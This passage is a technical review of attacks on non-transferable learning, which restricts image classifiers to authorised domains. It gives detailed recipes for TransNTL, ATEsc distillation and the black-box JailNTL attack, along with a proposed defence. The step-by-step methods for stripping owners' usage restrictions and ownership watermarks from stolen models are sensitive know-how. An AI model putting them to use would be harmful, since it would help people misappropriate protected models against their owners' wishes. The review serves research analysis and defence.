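Two other experiments come closer to testing the cause, because they change the network or its training. In the first, Hong and colleagues added a penalty on sharpness to TransNTL, their attack that fine-tunes on distorted authorised images. The penalty raised accuracy on the blocked domain by 3 to 6 points, on top of the 11 to 49 points gained from the rest of the attack. Sharpness therefore seems to be a minor obstacle to restoring the model, at least once the rest of the attack is in place.

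The other experiment retrained CUTI-domain with an extra term that made the network treat noisy authorised images like clean ones. The retrained network still scored only 10.0% on STL-10, so a block does not have to spread to noisy images. TransNTL then recovered nothing on STL-10, compared with 52.4 points from the unmodified version. On VisDA, where the authorised domain is computer-generated pictures of objects and the blocked domain is photographs, the attack still recovered 16.6 points, down from 20.9. The spread to noisy images therefore explains the success of TransNTL on the first pair of domains, but only a small part of it on VisDA.

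### Copying a blocked model without real data

Knowledge distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. In the data-free version, a third network, the generator, produces artificial images to replace real ones. Training alternates between two steps. The generator learns to produce images on which the student and teacher disagree, and the student then learns to match the teacher on them. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to blocked teachers. Making the copy requires the teacher's weights but no real images.

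Like their teachers, the students failed on the blocked domain, and they were also worse on the authorised domain than students of ordinary teachers. Batch normalisation is part of the reason. Batch normalisation layers store the mean and variance of each internal feature during training, and most data-free methods train the generator to produce images whose features match these stored values. In NTL training, half of each batch is authorised images and half is blocked images, so the stored values describe a mixture. Suppose a feature has a mean of 1 on authorised images and 5 on blocked ones, with a variance of 1 in each domain. The layer stores a mean of 3 and a variance of 5, and a generator can match both by producing some images of each kind.

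The search for disagreement makes this worse. Once the student has learned the authorised task, it disagrees with the teacher mainly on images that trigger the block. The generator produces more of these, and the student learns the block from them.

Hong and colleagues tested the role of the stored values by no longer requiring the generator to match them. With NAYER, an existing data-free method, this raised the student's accuracy on STL-10 from 10.4% to 29.3%. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, the authorised domain, fell from 48.7% to 40.8% because the generator produced poorer images.

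To stop the student from learning the block, they needed to tell the two kinds of artificial image apart. They used projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the pixels, within a fixed limit, in the direction most likely to change the predicted label. The teacher's labels for authorised images changed easily, while its labels for blocked images mostly stayed the same even after many steps. (Robustness here means only that the label stays the same, since the label itself is usually wrong.)

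Varying the training objective showed where this difference comes from. An ordinary model was fragile on both domains. Training a network to give all blocked images one label made it more robust on the blocked domain, because no boundary between classes runs through it. The full NTL objective, which also pushes the two domains apart inside the network, made it more robust still. These comparisons are better causal evidence than the loss landscapes because only one part of the training changed at a time.

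Their remedy, Adversarial Trap Escaping (ATEsc), perturbs every artificial image in this way. If the teacher's label changes, the student learns from the image. If the label stays the same, the image probably triggers the block, and the student learns to give a different output from the teacher's. The table shows results for NAYER and another data-free method, DFQ, and includes students trained on real images for comparison.

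| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (authorised) | Accuracy on STL-10 (blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked teacher | 90.8% | 10.4% |
| Student, real authorised images only | 80.4% | 58.1% |
| Student, real images from both domains | 76.6% | 10.5% |
| Student, DFQ | 52.5% | 11.8% |
| Student, DFQ with ATEsc | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Student, NAYER | 48.7% | 10.4% |
| Student, NAYER with ATEsc | 52.7% | 39.2% |

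ATEsc aims to transfer the authorised skill to a student network. It leaves the teacher unchanged, still scoring 10.4% on STL-10, so in that sense the result is not a counterexample to the block. But the student is a new network that largely escapes the block, with accuracy on the blocked domain rising to as much as 51.6%. This does not mean that the teacher has a hidden ability to classify STL-10 images, because the student trained only on real CIFAR-10 images reached 58.1% through ordinary transfer between the two datasets.

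This distinction may not matter to the owner, because someone with only the weights can still obtain a model that partly works on blocked data. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method could undermine this kind of protection. The loss in accuracy is large, since even the better student in the table is about 25 points below the teacher on CIFAR-10. The gain on blocked data is also unreliable. When house-number photographs were authorised and MNIST-M was blocked, one student trained with ATEsc scored only 12.9% on MNIST-M.

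In another test, the blocked domain was CIFAR-10 with a grid pattern stamped on each image, much as in an ownership proof. A DFQ student scored 72.3% on clean images and gave every stamped image the teacher's fixed label. Hong and colleagues treat this as a security risk because the copy inherits a hidden behaviour, but it would also let an owner recognise a stolen copy. ATEsc reduced the share of stamped images given that label to 11.4%.

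### Hidden ability or new learning

When a blocked model gives a single fixed answer that slight noise can trigger, this suggests that a learned override is replacing its normal output. The model may still compute the features it needs to classify blocked images, in which case an attack would only have to disable the override. Alternatively, blocking may destroy those features, and an attack would then have to teach the model the task again.

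Evidence on whether a blocked model's internal features still separate the classes is mixed. In two-dimensional maps of these features by Hong and colleagues, the authorised classes formed distinct clusters, while the blocked images lay in a separate region with their classes mixed together. But such maps can hide differences that exist in the full feature space. Deng and colleagues trained only a new last layer on an NTL model, and the accuracy they got suggests that its features did separate the classes to some extent, though NTL training itself may have created those features.

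Researchers have used linear probes, which are new last layers trained on a frozen network, to study a similar question in machine unlearning, which tries to make a network forget part of what it learned. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks to forget one class. After one method, which retrains the network with random labels for that class, the network's accuracy on the class was 0%, but a linear probe reached 92.5%, close to the original network's 94.0%.

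A network trained from scratch without the class also reached 77.4% with a probe, so features learned from the other nine classes must have been enough for that score. Only the unlearned model's 15-point lead over this control suggests that some hidden ability survived the unlearning. Models from three other unlearning methods scored below the control.

Probe results are therefore hard to interpret without a control network that has never seen the class. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports probe scores of 70% to 83% for four methods that had cut accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class to almost zero, and treats these scores as evidence that the class is recoverable. It may well be, but Gao and colleagues got similar scores from a network that had never seen the class. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) reports a probe score of about 10%, which is chance level. That is so far below the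 control of Gao and colleagues that the method seems to remove general features as well as the class itself.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) tries to recover a forgotten class without training on real images, which it uses only to measure the result. Training on labelled images could teach the last layer the class even if little of it had survived unlearning. The method generates random points in the network's feature space and selects those that the last layer assigns to a remaining class with low confidence. It relabels these points as the forgotten class, adds high-confidence points to preserve the other classes, and retrains only the last layer. Several unlearning methods left the class recoverable, but only some left it more recoverable than in a network never trained on it.

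Fast recovery is weaker evidence that a blocked model kept its ability, and means little without a control, because a good starting network can also learn a new task quickly. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that further training easily restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed in language models that write stories. Probes also found the relevant information still inside the models, most clearly when the suppression had used a low learning rate.

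Probing a blocked model would require at least two comparisons, one with an ordinary model and one with the network from which training started. The ordinary model shows what the probe can find when nothing has been suppressed. The starting network shows what was there before training, which matters because Hong and colleagues started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet that already had features for recognising animals and vehicles. Neither of the two diagnostic studies ran such a test. One measure in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compares each layer with its counterpart in the original network, and it could also help to locate a switch.

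Attacks that use no labels from the blocked domain cannot teach the model that domain's classes directly, but they may still need a control. TransNTL fine-tunes the model on CIFAR-10 images, which could rebuild the ordinary transfer to STL-10 from scratch. A fair control would be a network from the same pre-trained starting point, fine-tuned on the same few images with the same distortions. If the attacked model did better than this control on STL-10, the advantage would have to come from something the blocked model had retained. JailNTL leaves the weights unchanged, so no relearning can happen inside the blocked model.

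## Restoring performance with a few authorised images

TransNTL relies on the finding that a blocked model fails on slightly noisy authorised images much as it fails on blocked ones. An attacker with no blocked images can distort authorised images to trigger the failure, then train the network until it labels the distorted images normally. If the same mechanism causes both failures, this training should also restore performance on blocked images.

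Hong and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's weights and 10% of the labelled authorised training images. They trained their models on 8,000 images per domain, so the attacker has about 800. The attacker has no images from the blocked domain and doesn't need to know what the owner blocked. The attacker tries to raise accuracy on that domain without losing much on authorised data.

### How one update works

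Plain fine-tuning on clean authorised images leaves almost no error to correct, so TransNTL produces one by distorting the images. Each update of the weights runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 32 authorised images and compute the model's class probabilities for each.
2. Make three distorted copies of the batch. For the first, add random noise to every pixel. For the second, multiply every pixel by a random factor close to one, which changes bright pixels more than dark ones. For the third, blur the images.
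3. Measure how much the model's predictions on each distorted copy differ from its predictions on the clean batch, and keep the copy with the largest average difference.
4. Add that difference, with a weight, to the ordinary classification loss on the clean images.
5. Find the small change to the weights that would raise this total most, and compute the gradient there.
6. Apply that gradient to the original weights.

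In symbols, the three distortions of an image x are:

- additive noise: p(x) = x + δ
- multiplicative noise: p(x) = x ⊙ (1 + δ)
- blur: p(x) = x ⊗ k

Here δ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, where k is the 5-by-5 grid of weights.

The loss on clean images is the usual cross-entropy, where f(x)_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y:

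L_ft = average of −log f(x)_y over the authorised images

The matching term covers steps 2 and 3:

L_sd = max over p in P of the average of KL(f(p(x)), f(x))

P is the collection of distortions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the clean prediction f(x) as the target. The subscript stands for self-distillation, which is distillation with one network as both teacher and student. The combined loss is:

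L = L_ft + λ L_sd

Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.2.

Suppose a blocked model labels nearly all blocked images "truck". It gives a clean photograph of a horse a probability of 0.99 for "horse" and 0.01 for "truck". Noise swaps the two values, while blur changes them only to 0.90 and 0.10. The divergence is about 4.5 for noise and 0.1 for blur, so if the rest of the batch behaves similarly, the attack trains on the noisy copy. The gradient at the "horse" logit is then 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, compared with −0.01 for the clean photograph. Even when multiplied by λ, the noisy copy's gradient is about 20 times as large as the clean photograph's.

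A useless network could perfectly satisfy the matching term alone by giving every image the same answer. The cross-entropy term prevents this by keeping the clean predictions correct. Only the cross-entropy term uses labels, so an attacker can also use unlabelled images in the matching term. Xiang and colleagues later did this with blocked images they had altered to look authorised, which added 3 points in one test and 6 in another.

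### The sharpness penalty

Steps 5 and 6 are an adaptive form of sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing technique that steers training towards flat minima. Hong and colleagues added it because they had found very sharp minima on the authorised domain. They define sharpness as the largest rise in the loss that a limited change ε to the weights θ can cause:

L_sharp = max over ε of [L(θ + ε) − L(θ)], subject to ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

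T is a diagonal matrix that holds the size of each weight, so T⁻¹ε expresses every change as a fraction of the weight it affects. The length of this vector can be at most ρ, which is set at 0.5. Using relative changes avoids the scaling problem of ordinary sharpness measures.

Adding L_sharp to L cancels the term L(θ) and leaves only the worst loss in the neighbourhood:

minimise over θ: max over ε of L(θ + ε)

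An exact search for the worst change would take too long. Hong and colleagues instead treat the loss as a straight slope near θ, which gives a formula for the change:

ε* = ρ T²∇L / ‖T∇L‖

where ∇L is the gradient of the combined loss. For a network with just two weights, 2.0 and 0.5, and gradients of 0.3 and 0.4, the formula gives changes of about 0.95 and 0.08. These are 47% and 16% of the weights, and √(0.47² + 0.16²) is about 0.5, as the limit requires. The larger weight moves much further even though its gradient is smaller.

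Each update needs two gradient computations, one to find ε* and one at the changed weights. With 800 images, the full 200 epochs take 5,000 updates. Hong and colleagues ran their experiments on a machine with one consumer graphics card, so the computing power required is unlikely to prevent an attack.

### How much accuracy came back

One experiment tested TransNTL on a model that used CUTI-domain to block STL-10, with CIFAR-10 as the authorised domain. The attack raised the model's accuracy on STL-10 from 9.9% to 62.3%. An ordinary model scored 68.5%, so the attack recovered 89% of the lost accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.3% to 80.2%.

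The other natural domain pairs gave these results. "Other digits" stands for digit collections other than the authorised one.

| Authorised → blocked | Blocking method | Ordinary model, blocked domain | Before attack | After TransNTL | Gap closed | Change on authorised domain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → other digits | Original NTL | 47.5% | 12.2% | 37.6% | 72% | −0.8 |
| MNIST → other digits | CUTI-domain | 47.5% | 8.7% | 48.4% | 102% | −0.3 |
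| House numbers → other digits | Original NTL | 54.7% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 85% | −0.4 |
| House numbers → other digits | CUTI-domain | 54.7% | 10.9% | 55.3% | 101% | −1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | Original NTL | 68.5% | 10.1% | 49.7% | 68% | −1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | CUTI-domain | 68.5% | 9.9% | 62.3% | 89% | −4.1 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | Original NTL | 62.4% | 11.1% | 60.3% | 96% | −0.5 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | CUTI-domain | 62.4% | 10.2% | 65.2% | 105% | −3.0 |
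| VisDA, synthetic → photographs | Original NTL | 34.0% | 5.5% | 22.5% | 60% | −4.6 |
| VisDA, synthetic → photographs | CUTI-domain | 34.0% | 10.3% | 31.2% | 88% | −2.3 |

TransNTL closed at least 60% of the gap in every case. On VisDA the result was still a poor classifier, because an ordinary model scores only 34.0% on the photographs.

Three figures exceed 100%, although the attacker had no labelled blocked images to train on. This is probably because training on distorted images helps a network handle unfamiliar domains, whether or not it has been blocked, and the ordinary models had no such training.

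Tests on other network designs make this clearer. An ordinary VGG-19 network with batch normalisation scored 17.0% on the VisDA photographs, and the CUTI-domain version scored 10.6%. After TransNTL, the blocked version reached 28.9%, almost 12 points above the ordinary model. About two-thirds of that gain therefore exceeded what blocking had removed. A fairer ceiling would be the accuracy of an ordinary model given the same 200 epochs of training on distorted images. Without that comparison, the 89% for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 may overstate how much suppressed ability the attack recovered, since some of the accuracy may be newly learned.

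Hong and colleagues also do not report how well the public ImageNet weights that the protected networks were built from would perform on STL-10 after the same fine-tuning. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether stealing this model improves accuracy enough to justify the effort.

CUTI-domain ended with higher blocked accuracy than the original NTL method on all five pairs, so the newer method is more vulnerable. This is possibly because the original method also separates the two domains in the network's internal features, while CUTI-domain works only on the outputs. A network that still processes blocked images much like authorised ones should be easier to repair. NTLBench is consistent with this explanation, since the original method was the only one of the five methods that separated internal features, and it had the lowest blocked accuracy after TransNTL.

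Halving the attacker's data made only a modest difference. With 5% of the authorised images, TransNTL raised STL-10 accuracy to 41.5% against the original method and 60.2% against CUTI-domain. With 1%, or 80 images, it still reached 57.2% against CUTI-domain.

### The rival attacks

Hong and colleagues compared TransNTL with six existing attacks designed to remove watermarks or backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger pattern. They gave each attack the same 10% of the data. The table covers the same ten cases as before.

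| Attack | Method | Largest gain on blocked data | Cases with a gain of at least 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTAL | Fine-tunes all layers | 0.2 points | None |
| RTAL | Resets the last layer, then trains all layers | 2.8 points | None |
| Fine-pruning | Removes units that are inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes | 3.0 points | None |
| NAD | Fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention maps | 40.2 points | CUTI-domain on STL-10 → CIFAR-10 (to 50.4%) and on VisDA (to 25.4%) |
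| i-BAU | Searches for pixel changes that cause errors, then trains the model to resist them | 26.3 points | CUTI-domain on STL-10 → CIFAR-10 (to 36.5%) |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes with a sharpness penalty | 25.9 points | CUTI-domain on MNIST → other digits (to 34.6%) and on CIFAR-10 → STL-10 (to 26.7%); original NTL on house numbers → other digits (to 22.6%) |

The attacks compared with TransNTL gained at least 10 points in only six of 60 tests, five of them against CUTI-domain. NAD's best result closed 77% of the gap, so a block could largely fail against an attack that wasn't designed for it. TransNTL still did better in every case.

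The comparison probably overstates TransNTL's advantage somewhat. For four of the six competing methods, Hong and colleagues followed the implementations in a benchmark for backdoor research, where the task is different. On VisDA, for example, NAD cut the original NTL model's authorised accuracy from 94.0% to 9.0%, and FT-SAM cut it to 12.0%. An attacker who saw accuracy fall that far would lower the learning rate and try again.

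### Which part of the attack does the work

To separate each term's contribution, Hong and colleagues ran the attack with only the cross-entropy term, then added the matching term, and then the sharpness penalty.

| Case | Before | Plain fine-tuning | With matching | Full TransNTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10, original NTL | 10.1% | 10.1% | 44.8% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10, CUTI-domain | 9.9% | 9.9% | 59.3% | 62.3% |
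| VisDA, original NTL | 5.5% | 5.6% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| VisDA, CUTI-domain | 10.3% | 10.3% | 28.3% | 31.2% |

For CUTI-domain on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, plain fine-tuning added 0.0 points, adding matching raised the gain to 49.4 points, and adding the sharpness penalty raised it to 52.4. Matching therefore accounted for 94% of the gain. The penalty's 3-point contribution is hard to distinguish from chance in a single case, because each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points on a test set of 1,000 images. But the penalty helped in all four cases, and on VisDA with the original NTL method it also restored 2.1 points of authorised accuracy lost through matching.

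FT-SAM roughly shows what a sharpness penalty can do without distorted images. It gained 16.8 points in the same CUTI-domain case, far more than the three points gained by adding the penalty to matching. The two parts of TransNTL may therefore overlap, with either able to weaken the block on its own. This comparison is only suggestive because FT-SAM and TransNTL used different settings.

The ablation omits a simpler attack. Since the attacker has labels for the authorised images, they could train on distorted copies with the correct labels and drop the matching term. If that worked equally well, the distorted images would be the important part of the attack, and the self-distillation would be a refinement. Ordinary data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of images, could then also remove a block by accident.

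Choosing settings is hard for an attacker who has no blocked images on which to measure progress. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a very small λ limited the recovery, as did very strong noise or blur, especially against the original NTL method. VisDA was less sensitive, and the size of ρ made little difference on either pair. An attacker can get some guidance by checking whether the model still gives all distorted authorised images the same label. This check does not guarantee success on the blocked domain, although the same settings worked on every pair in these experiments.

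### Ownership proofs and patch authorisation

Hong and colleagues also attacked both protective uses of a patch. Ownership proofs block images that carry the patch, while patch-based authorisation blocks everything except authorised images that carry it.

| Use and data | Blocking method | Ordinary model, blocked data | Before attack | After TransNTL | Gap closed | Change on authorised data (points) |
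|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, CIFAR-10 | Original NTL | 61.5% | 9.5% | 38.3% | 55% | −3.9 |
| Ownership, CIFAR-10 | CUTI-domain | 61.5% | 10.5% | 54.0% | 85% | −3.6 |
| Ownership, VisDA | Original NTL | 94.0% | 16.3% | 85.3% | 89% | −3.0 |
| Ownership, VisDA | CUTI-domain | 94.0% | 17.6% | 89.3% | 94% | −4.8 |
| Authorisation, CIFAR-10 | Original NTL | 71.9% | 30.4% | 42.0% | 28% | −0.4 |
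| Authorisation, CIFAR-10 | CUTI-domain | 71.9% | 37.2% | 63.4% | 76% | −2.7 |
| Authorisation, VisDA | Original NTL | 55.1% | 17.1% | 45.8% | 76% | −5.5 |
| Authorisation, VisDA | CUTI-domain | 55.1% | 20.0% | 47.8% | 79% | −4.9 |

Hong and colleagues report an improvement of up to 72% in their abstract. This is the 71.7-point gain for CUTI-domain in the VisDA ownership test, where the "blocked domain" is the authorised pictures with a patch added. The best gain on a natural domain was 55.0 points, for CUTI-domain with STL-10 authorised and CIFAR-10 blocked. A larger gain is possible in the patched test because an ordinary model scores 94.0% on patched pictures, which leaves more accuracy to recover. As a share of the accuracy to be recovered, the natural-domain gain was larger, at 105% against 94%.

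On VisDA, the attack cut the difference between the CUTI-domain model's scores on clean and patched images from 77.5 points to 1.0, about the same as for an ordinary model, so the owner can no longer use the difference as evidence. On CIFAR-10, the patch lowered even an ordinary model's score by 25 points. It lowered the attacked CUTI-domain model's score by 29 points, which an owner would struggle to present as proof, and the attacked NTL model's score by 39 points, which leaves the owner some evidence.

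A thief can do all this without knowing what the patch looks like, which undermines the reassuring watermark tests by Wang and colleagues.

Several other attacks also did well in the VisDA ownership tests. FT-SAM raised CUTI-domain to 83.2% on patched images, only six points below TransNTL, and fine-pruning raised the original NTL method to 53.9%. Even RTAL, which resembles an attack that failed completely in Wang and colleagues' tests, gained 17.1 points against the original NTL method. On CIFAR-10 the same attacks mostly failed, so a watermark that survives removal on one dataset may not survive on another.

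Patch authorisation was weaker even before any attack, when the CIFAR-10 models still labelled 30–37% of unauthorised images correctly, several times the chance level. TransNTL raised this to 63.4% for CUTI-domain but only 42.0% for the original NTL method, the least complete restoration in any of its main tests. A customer who can see the patch could more easily paste it onto unpatched images of the authorised kind, which the model would then accept. TransNTL matters more for images from other sources, on which the patch alone is not supposed to work.

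### A defence built from the attack

Hong and colleagues propose to fix the weakness before the owner releases the model. During blocking, the owner also trains the network to give distorted authorised images the same predictions as clean ones. The extra term is the attack's matching term, computed on all the authorised training data:

L_defence = max over p in P of the average of KL(f(p(x)), f(x))

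L_robust = L_NTL + λ_df L_defence

L_NTL is the blocking objective and λ_df sets the weight of the extra term. Applied to CUTI-domain, this gives R-CUTI.

| Blocked domain | Method | Before attack | After TransNTL | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | CUTI-domain | 9.9% | 62.3% | 89% |
| STL-10 | R-CUTI | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| VisDA photographs | CUTI-domain | 10.3% | 31.2% | 88% |
| VisDA photographs | R-CUTI | 7.0% | 23.6% | 61% |

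R-CUTI lowered authorised accuracy by less than a point on CIFAR-10 and raised it by two points on VisDA. On STL-10 it stopped the attack completely, because the matching term has almost nothing to correct in a network that already responds to distorted images as it does to clean ones.

The defence only partly worked on VisDA, perhaps because the defended network did not learn full consistency there, or because fine-tuning rebuilt some of the ordinary transfer from synthetic images to photographs. Testing plain fine-tuning against R-CUTI would help to distinguish these explanations, but Hong and colleagues do not report such a test.

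The attack on R-CUTI used the same distortions that R-CUTI was trained on. The zero on STL-10 is therefore weak evidence of how it would withstand an attacker who chose different ones, such as changes of colour, contrast or texture. That attacker could apply dozens of distortions to their own authorised images and look for any that make the model suddenly confident in a single label. One such distortion would be enough to give the attack an error to correct, so the owner has to anticipate them all. Even that may not be enough, since SOPHON failed against an optimiser that had been simulated in its training.

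Training on more kinds of distortion would remove more of these weaknesses, but it would also reduce the range of images the model is blocked on. For target-specified NTL this may be welcome, because a licensed customer with a grainy camera would get useful answers again. For source-only NTL it creates a contradiction. H-NTL, a 2024 blocking method described in the survey by Hong and colleagues, has a source-only version that treats strongly altered authorised images, including blurred ones, as the blocked domain. The network would have to label blurred images correctly to satisfy the defence, but fail on them to maintain the block. Hong and colleagues tested R-CUTI only with a known blocked domain, where both requirements can be met.

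### Newer blocking methods

In 2025, NTLBench tested the TransNTL attack on five methods, including H-NTL, SOPHON and CUPI-domain, a successor to CUTI-domain. The attack brought all five to between 44% and 64% on STL-10. The benchmark did not include R-CUTI, so the only published attack results for that defence in these studies come from its designers' own two tests. In the accompanying survey, Hong and colleagues still call robustness against attacks an open challenge.

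Some later work has concentrated on other problems. *Adaptive Bayesian Early-Exit Networks for Efficient Non-Transferable Learning* (Luan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists three main difficulties with current methods: slow training, slow inference and the use of one fixed network for both domains. It does not list vulnerability to attacks. IP-CLIP restricts a vision–language model, which processes images and text together, by adding a module to a frozen network. *SIF* (2026), a paper on identifying stolen vision–language models, says that IP-CLIP does not consider changes that users might make later. Someone with IP-CLIP's weights might not even need TransNTL, because removing the added module should restore the original network.

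## Restoring performance without touching the weights

TransNTL needs the model's weights, so an owner can prevent it by keeping the model on a server and selling only its predictions. JailNTL attacks models deployed this way. It leaves the model unchanged and alters blocked images to resemble authorised ones, so that the model labels them normally. Xiang and colleagues present it as the first black-box attack on non-transferable learning.

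JailNTL's attacker has the model's logits, some unlabelled blocked images and 1% of the authorised training data. For CIFAR-10, that 1% is 80 to 500 images, depending on the size of the owner's training set. None of JailNTL's losses uses the labels on the authorised images, so unlabelled ones should work too. The attack trains directly on the blocked images that the attacker wants to classify.

Like JailNTL, test-time adaptation starts with a trained model and unlabelled test images from an unfamiliar source. It changes the model, for example by updating its batch normalisation statistics or adjusting its weights to make its predictions more confident. JailNTL instead adapts the images and leaves the model fixed, so protecting the weights does not stop it.

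### Making blocked images look authorised

The attacker trains an image translator, G, which takes a blocked image and returns an altered version. A second network, the discriminator D_a, estimates the probability that an image is a genuine authorised one. The two train against each other on an adversarial loss, where x_a is an authorised image and x_b a blocked one:

L_adv = average of log D_a(x_a) + average of log(1 − D_a(G(x_b)))

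The discriminator is trained to raise this value and the translator to lower it. If the discriminator gives real CIFAR-10 images a probability of 0.9 and translated STL-10 images 0.1, the loss is about −0.21. If the translator improves until the discriminator can't tell the two apart and gives every image 0.5, the loss falls to about −1.39.

The adversarial loss rewards a convincing style but ignores which object the image shows. A translator could fool the discriminator by turning a horse into a perfectly good CIFAR-10 truck. To discourage this, JailNTL adds a reverse translator, R, which has to rebuild the original image from the translated one:

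L_cs = average of ‖R(G(x_b)) − x_b‖₁

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. If the translated image has lost the horse, the reverse translator cannot rebuild it and the loss is high. This technique, called cycle consistency, makes the object likely to survive but does not guarantee it. For example, the loss would be zero if the translator swapped horses and deer and the reverse translator swapped them back.

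JailNTL also runs the cycle in the other direction. The reverse translator makes authorised images look blocked, a second discriminator D_b judges the results, and G has to restore the originals:

L_adv^r = average of log D_b(x_b) + average of log(1 − D_b(R(x_a)))

L_cs^r = average of ‖G(R(x_a)) − x_a‖₁

The loss for the whole translation stage is:

L_trans = L_adv + L_adv^r + λ_cs (L_cs + L_cs^r)

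where λ_cs sets the weight of the two reconstruction losses. Xiang and colleagues resized all images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained the networks on one consumer graphics card, in batches of five.

### Learning from the model's answers

Two further losses use the blocked model's tendency to give most blocked images the same label with unusual confidence. If a translated image still triggers the block, the model's outputs should show this pattern.

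The confidence loss compares the entropy of the model's predictions on authorised and translated images. With H(x) for the entropy of the model's class probabilities for image x, and N for the number of images in a batch:

L_cf = (1/N) Σ |H(x_a) − H(G(x_b))|

The aim is to match the model's confidence on authorised images rather than to maximise confidence, because a blocked model can be more confident on blocked images than on authorised ones.

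The class-balance loss works on whole batches. If the model gives label i to nᵢ of the N images, that label's share is P(i) = nᵢ/N. The loss compares the entropy of these shares, H(P), for translated and authorised images:

L_ba = |H(P_translated) − H(P_authorised)|

A batch of five authorised images with five different labels has an entropy of 1.61. If the model calls all five translated images "truck", their entropy is zero and the loss is 1.61. The measure is crude for such small batches. If two of the five images share a label, the entropy is 1.33, so the entropies of two batches that the model labels perfectly can differ by 0.28 by chance.

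The full objective is:

L_total = L_trans + λ_cf L_cf + λ_ba L_ba

To train on the last two terms, the attacker has to know how a change in the translated image would change the model's outputs. With the weights, backpropagation would give this gradient exactly. Without them, the attacker can estimate it by finite differences, a form of zeroth-order gradient estimation, which uses only the values of a function. In its simplest form, the method changes one pixel value by a small step h and observes the effect on the loss:

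∂L/∂xⱼ ≈ [L(x + h eⱼ) − L(x)] / h

Here eⱼ is a pattern that is 1 at pixel value j and 0 elsewhere. If a step of 0.01 raises the loss from 0.500 to 0.503, the estimated slope is 0.3. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so a full estimate for a single image would take 12,289 queries. A cheaper version changes all the values at once, following a random pattern u of +1s and −1s:

g ≈ ([L(x + h u) − L(x)] / h) × u

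One such estimate is very noisy, but the average over many patterns approaches the true gradient. The attacker owns the translator, so they can then backpropagate the estimate from the image to the translator's weights.

Xiang and colleagues use finite differences but do not give their formula, step size or number of queries, so it is hard to say what this stage would cost against a paid service. The class-balance loss is also poorly suited to finite differences, because it changes only when the model's predicted class for some image changes, so a small step will usually give a slope of zero.

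After training, the attacker translates each blocked image and sends it to the model. This takes one query per image, the same as for any other customer.

### Results with 1% of the authorised data

Xiang and colleagues tested JailNTL on three pairs of domains and two blocking methods. They gave JailNTL and TransNTL the same 1% of the authorised data. They do not report results for ordinary models, so the gap estimates below use the ordinary models from the TransNTL experiments. Those models scored 68.5% on STL-10, 62.4% on CIFAR-10 and 34.0% on the VisDA photographs.

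| Authorised → blocked | Blocking method | Blocked domain, before attack | After TransNTL | After JailNTL | Gap closed by JailNTL (estimate) | Change on authorised domain, TransNTL (points) | Change on authorised domain, JailNTL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | Original NTL | 9.8% | 27.2% | 61.4% | 88% | −5.8 | −4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | CUTI-domain | 9.0% | 60.3% | 64.7% | 94% | −10.1 | −3.3 |
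| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | Original NTL | 11.0% | 37.7% | 39.8% | 56% | −9.7 | −0.8 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | CUTI-domain | 9.9% | 55.9% | 43.5% | 64% | −8.9 | −2.7 |
| VisDA, synthetic → photographs | Original NTL | 6.7% | 11.1% | 21.7% | 55% | −18.1 | −1.5 |
| VisDA, synthetic → photographs | CUTI-domain | 10.0% | 33.5% | 25.4% | 64% | −8.6 | −1.1 |

The paper's abstract overstates these results by presenting JailNTL as far better than existing white-box attacks. JailNTL beat TransNTL in four of the six cases, by 34.2, 10.6, 4.4 and 2.1 points. The introduction cites the largest of these margins, which comes from the first row. TransNTL won the other two cases, both against CUTI-domain, by 12.4 and 8.1 points. Over all six cases JailNTL averaged 42.8% and TransNTL 37.6%, but without the first row TransNTL would be slightly ahead, at 39.7% to 39.0%. It is still remarkable that an attacker without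 the weights can do roughly as well as one who has them.

The two attacks also use different data. JailNTL trains on unlabelled blocked images, which TransNTL doesn't use, but TransNTL needs labels on the authorised images. The 1% limit probably hurts TransNTL as well. In its designers' tests with 10% of the data, TransNTL reached 60.3% on CIFAR-10 against the original NTL method, compared with 37.7% here. Xiang and colleagues do not report how JailNTL performs with more than 1% of the data.

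They did test both attacks with half as much data, and the supplement to their paper again describes JailNTL as better overall. As before, JailNTL won in four cases and TransNTL in two. With less data, JailNTL's score fell by 6.8 points in the first case, 4.7 in the last, and less than two in three others. In the remaining case, CUTI-domain with CIFAR-10 blocked, its score rose by 1.4 points. That increase suggests that a difference of a point or two between the attacks means little, especially as the tables don't show the spread over repeated runs.

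JailNTL does not alter the model, but it still loses a little performance on the authorised domain because every test image passes through the translator. Xiang and colleagues set it up this way because they assume that the attacker cannot tell which domain an image comes from. An attacker who can tell could send authorised images directly to the model and lose nothing. A TransNTL attacker who can tell could do the same by keeping a copy of the original weights and using it for authorised images. JailNTL's advantage on the authorised domain therefore matters only when the attacker cannot tell the domains apart.

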